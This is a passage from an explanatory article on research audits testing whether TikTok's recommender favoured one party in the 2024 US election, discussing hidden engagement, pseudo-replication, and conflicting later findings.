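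Only TikTok knows how long people watch, so the researchers calculated how much the two sides' videos would have to differ on some hidden measure of engagement to explain the skew. Republican-aligned videos did slightly better on a combined measure of comments, likes, shares and plays. The hidden difference would have to be at least 9.4 times as large as that one, which the researchers consider unlikely. But the visible difference was only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the hidden one would have to be only about 0.2. Under other assumptions about how engagement is distributed, it would have to be 0.6 or 0.7. A difference of 0.2 in something like the share of viewers who finish a video is large but possible, though 0.7 is hard to imagine.

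Attack videos may well have hidden engagement. Biswas, Sabet and Lin (2025), in *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, analysed 51,680 political videos and found that toxic and partisan ones consistently drew more engagement. A recommender that promoted engaging videos could therefore spread attacks on Democrats without taking party into account. Viewers would still see a partisan imbalance, but changing how the recommender treats the parties would be the wrong remedy. Ibrahim's team accepts that it can't say whether the skew comes from deliberate design, the way the system responds to the content around it, or both.

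### Whether the result would hold again

A partisan gap can also look much more certain than it is if researchers count repeated observations of the same accounts as independent. Ibrahim and Girmay tested whether TikTok hides one side's political videos by recording each video's views every hour, for a total of 556,946 observations. When they pooled these, one side seemed to get far less reach than the other, with a probability of less than 1 in 10¹⁴⁰ that the difference was due to chance. The gap disappeared when they gave each account a single value. The pooled analysis had counted the same videos repeatedly, and the side that looked suppressed also had larger accounts and, on Israel and Palestine, posted mostly in Arabic.

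The *Nature* study is less vulnerable to this mistake. Ibrahim and Girmay report that it groups its errors by account and week instead of treating 280,000 recommendations as independent tests. Its evidence comes from about 135 pairs of accounts, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for gaps this large.

Nobody has been able to repeat the audit under the same conditions. The researchers had planned to continue until after the inauguration in January, but had to stop when TikTok improved its bot detection after 11 November 2024. A later repeat might not settle the matter, because Mosnar and colleagues concluded that such findings often hold only in the short term.

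Pecher and colleagues later found the opposite lean. Their accounts, which ran in September 2025 and January 2026, drifted towards videos opposing right-wing politics. The researchers note that this contradicts earlier audits and suggest that events in the country may be the reason. One possibility is that TikTok favours attacks on whoever is in power. The president was a Democrat in 2024 and a Republican by the time of the later audit. If so, both audits could be accurate without TikTok having a lasting preference for either party.

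But the audits differ in too many other ways to confirm this. Pecher's accounts used TikTok's website instead of phones, and liked and bookmarked videos that matched their views. GPT-4.1 also had no neutral label, whereas Ibrahim's models labelled more than a third of the political videos neutral. Ibrahim's team has published its political videos, and Pecher's team shares its data on request. Labelling both sets with the same prompt, and checking a few hundred videos from each party by hand, would show how much of the reversal comes from the labels.
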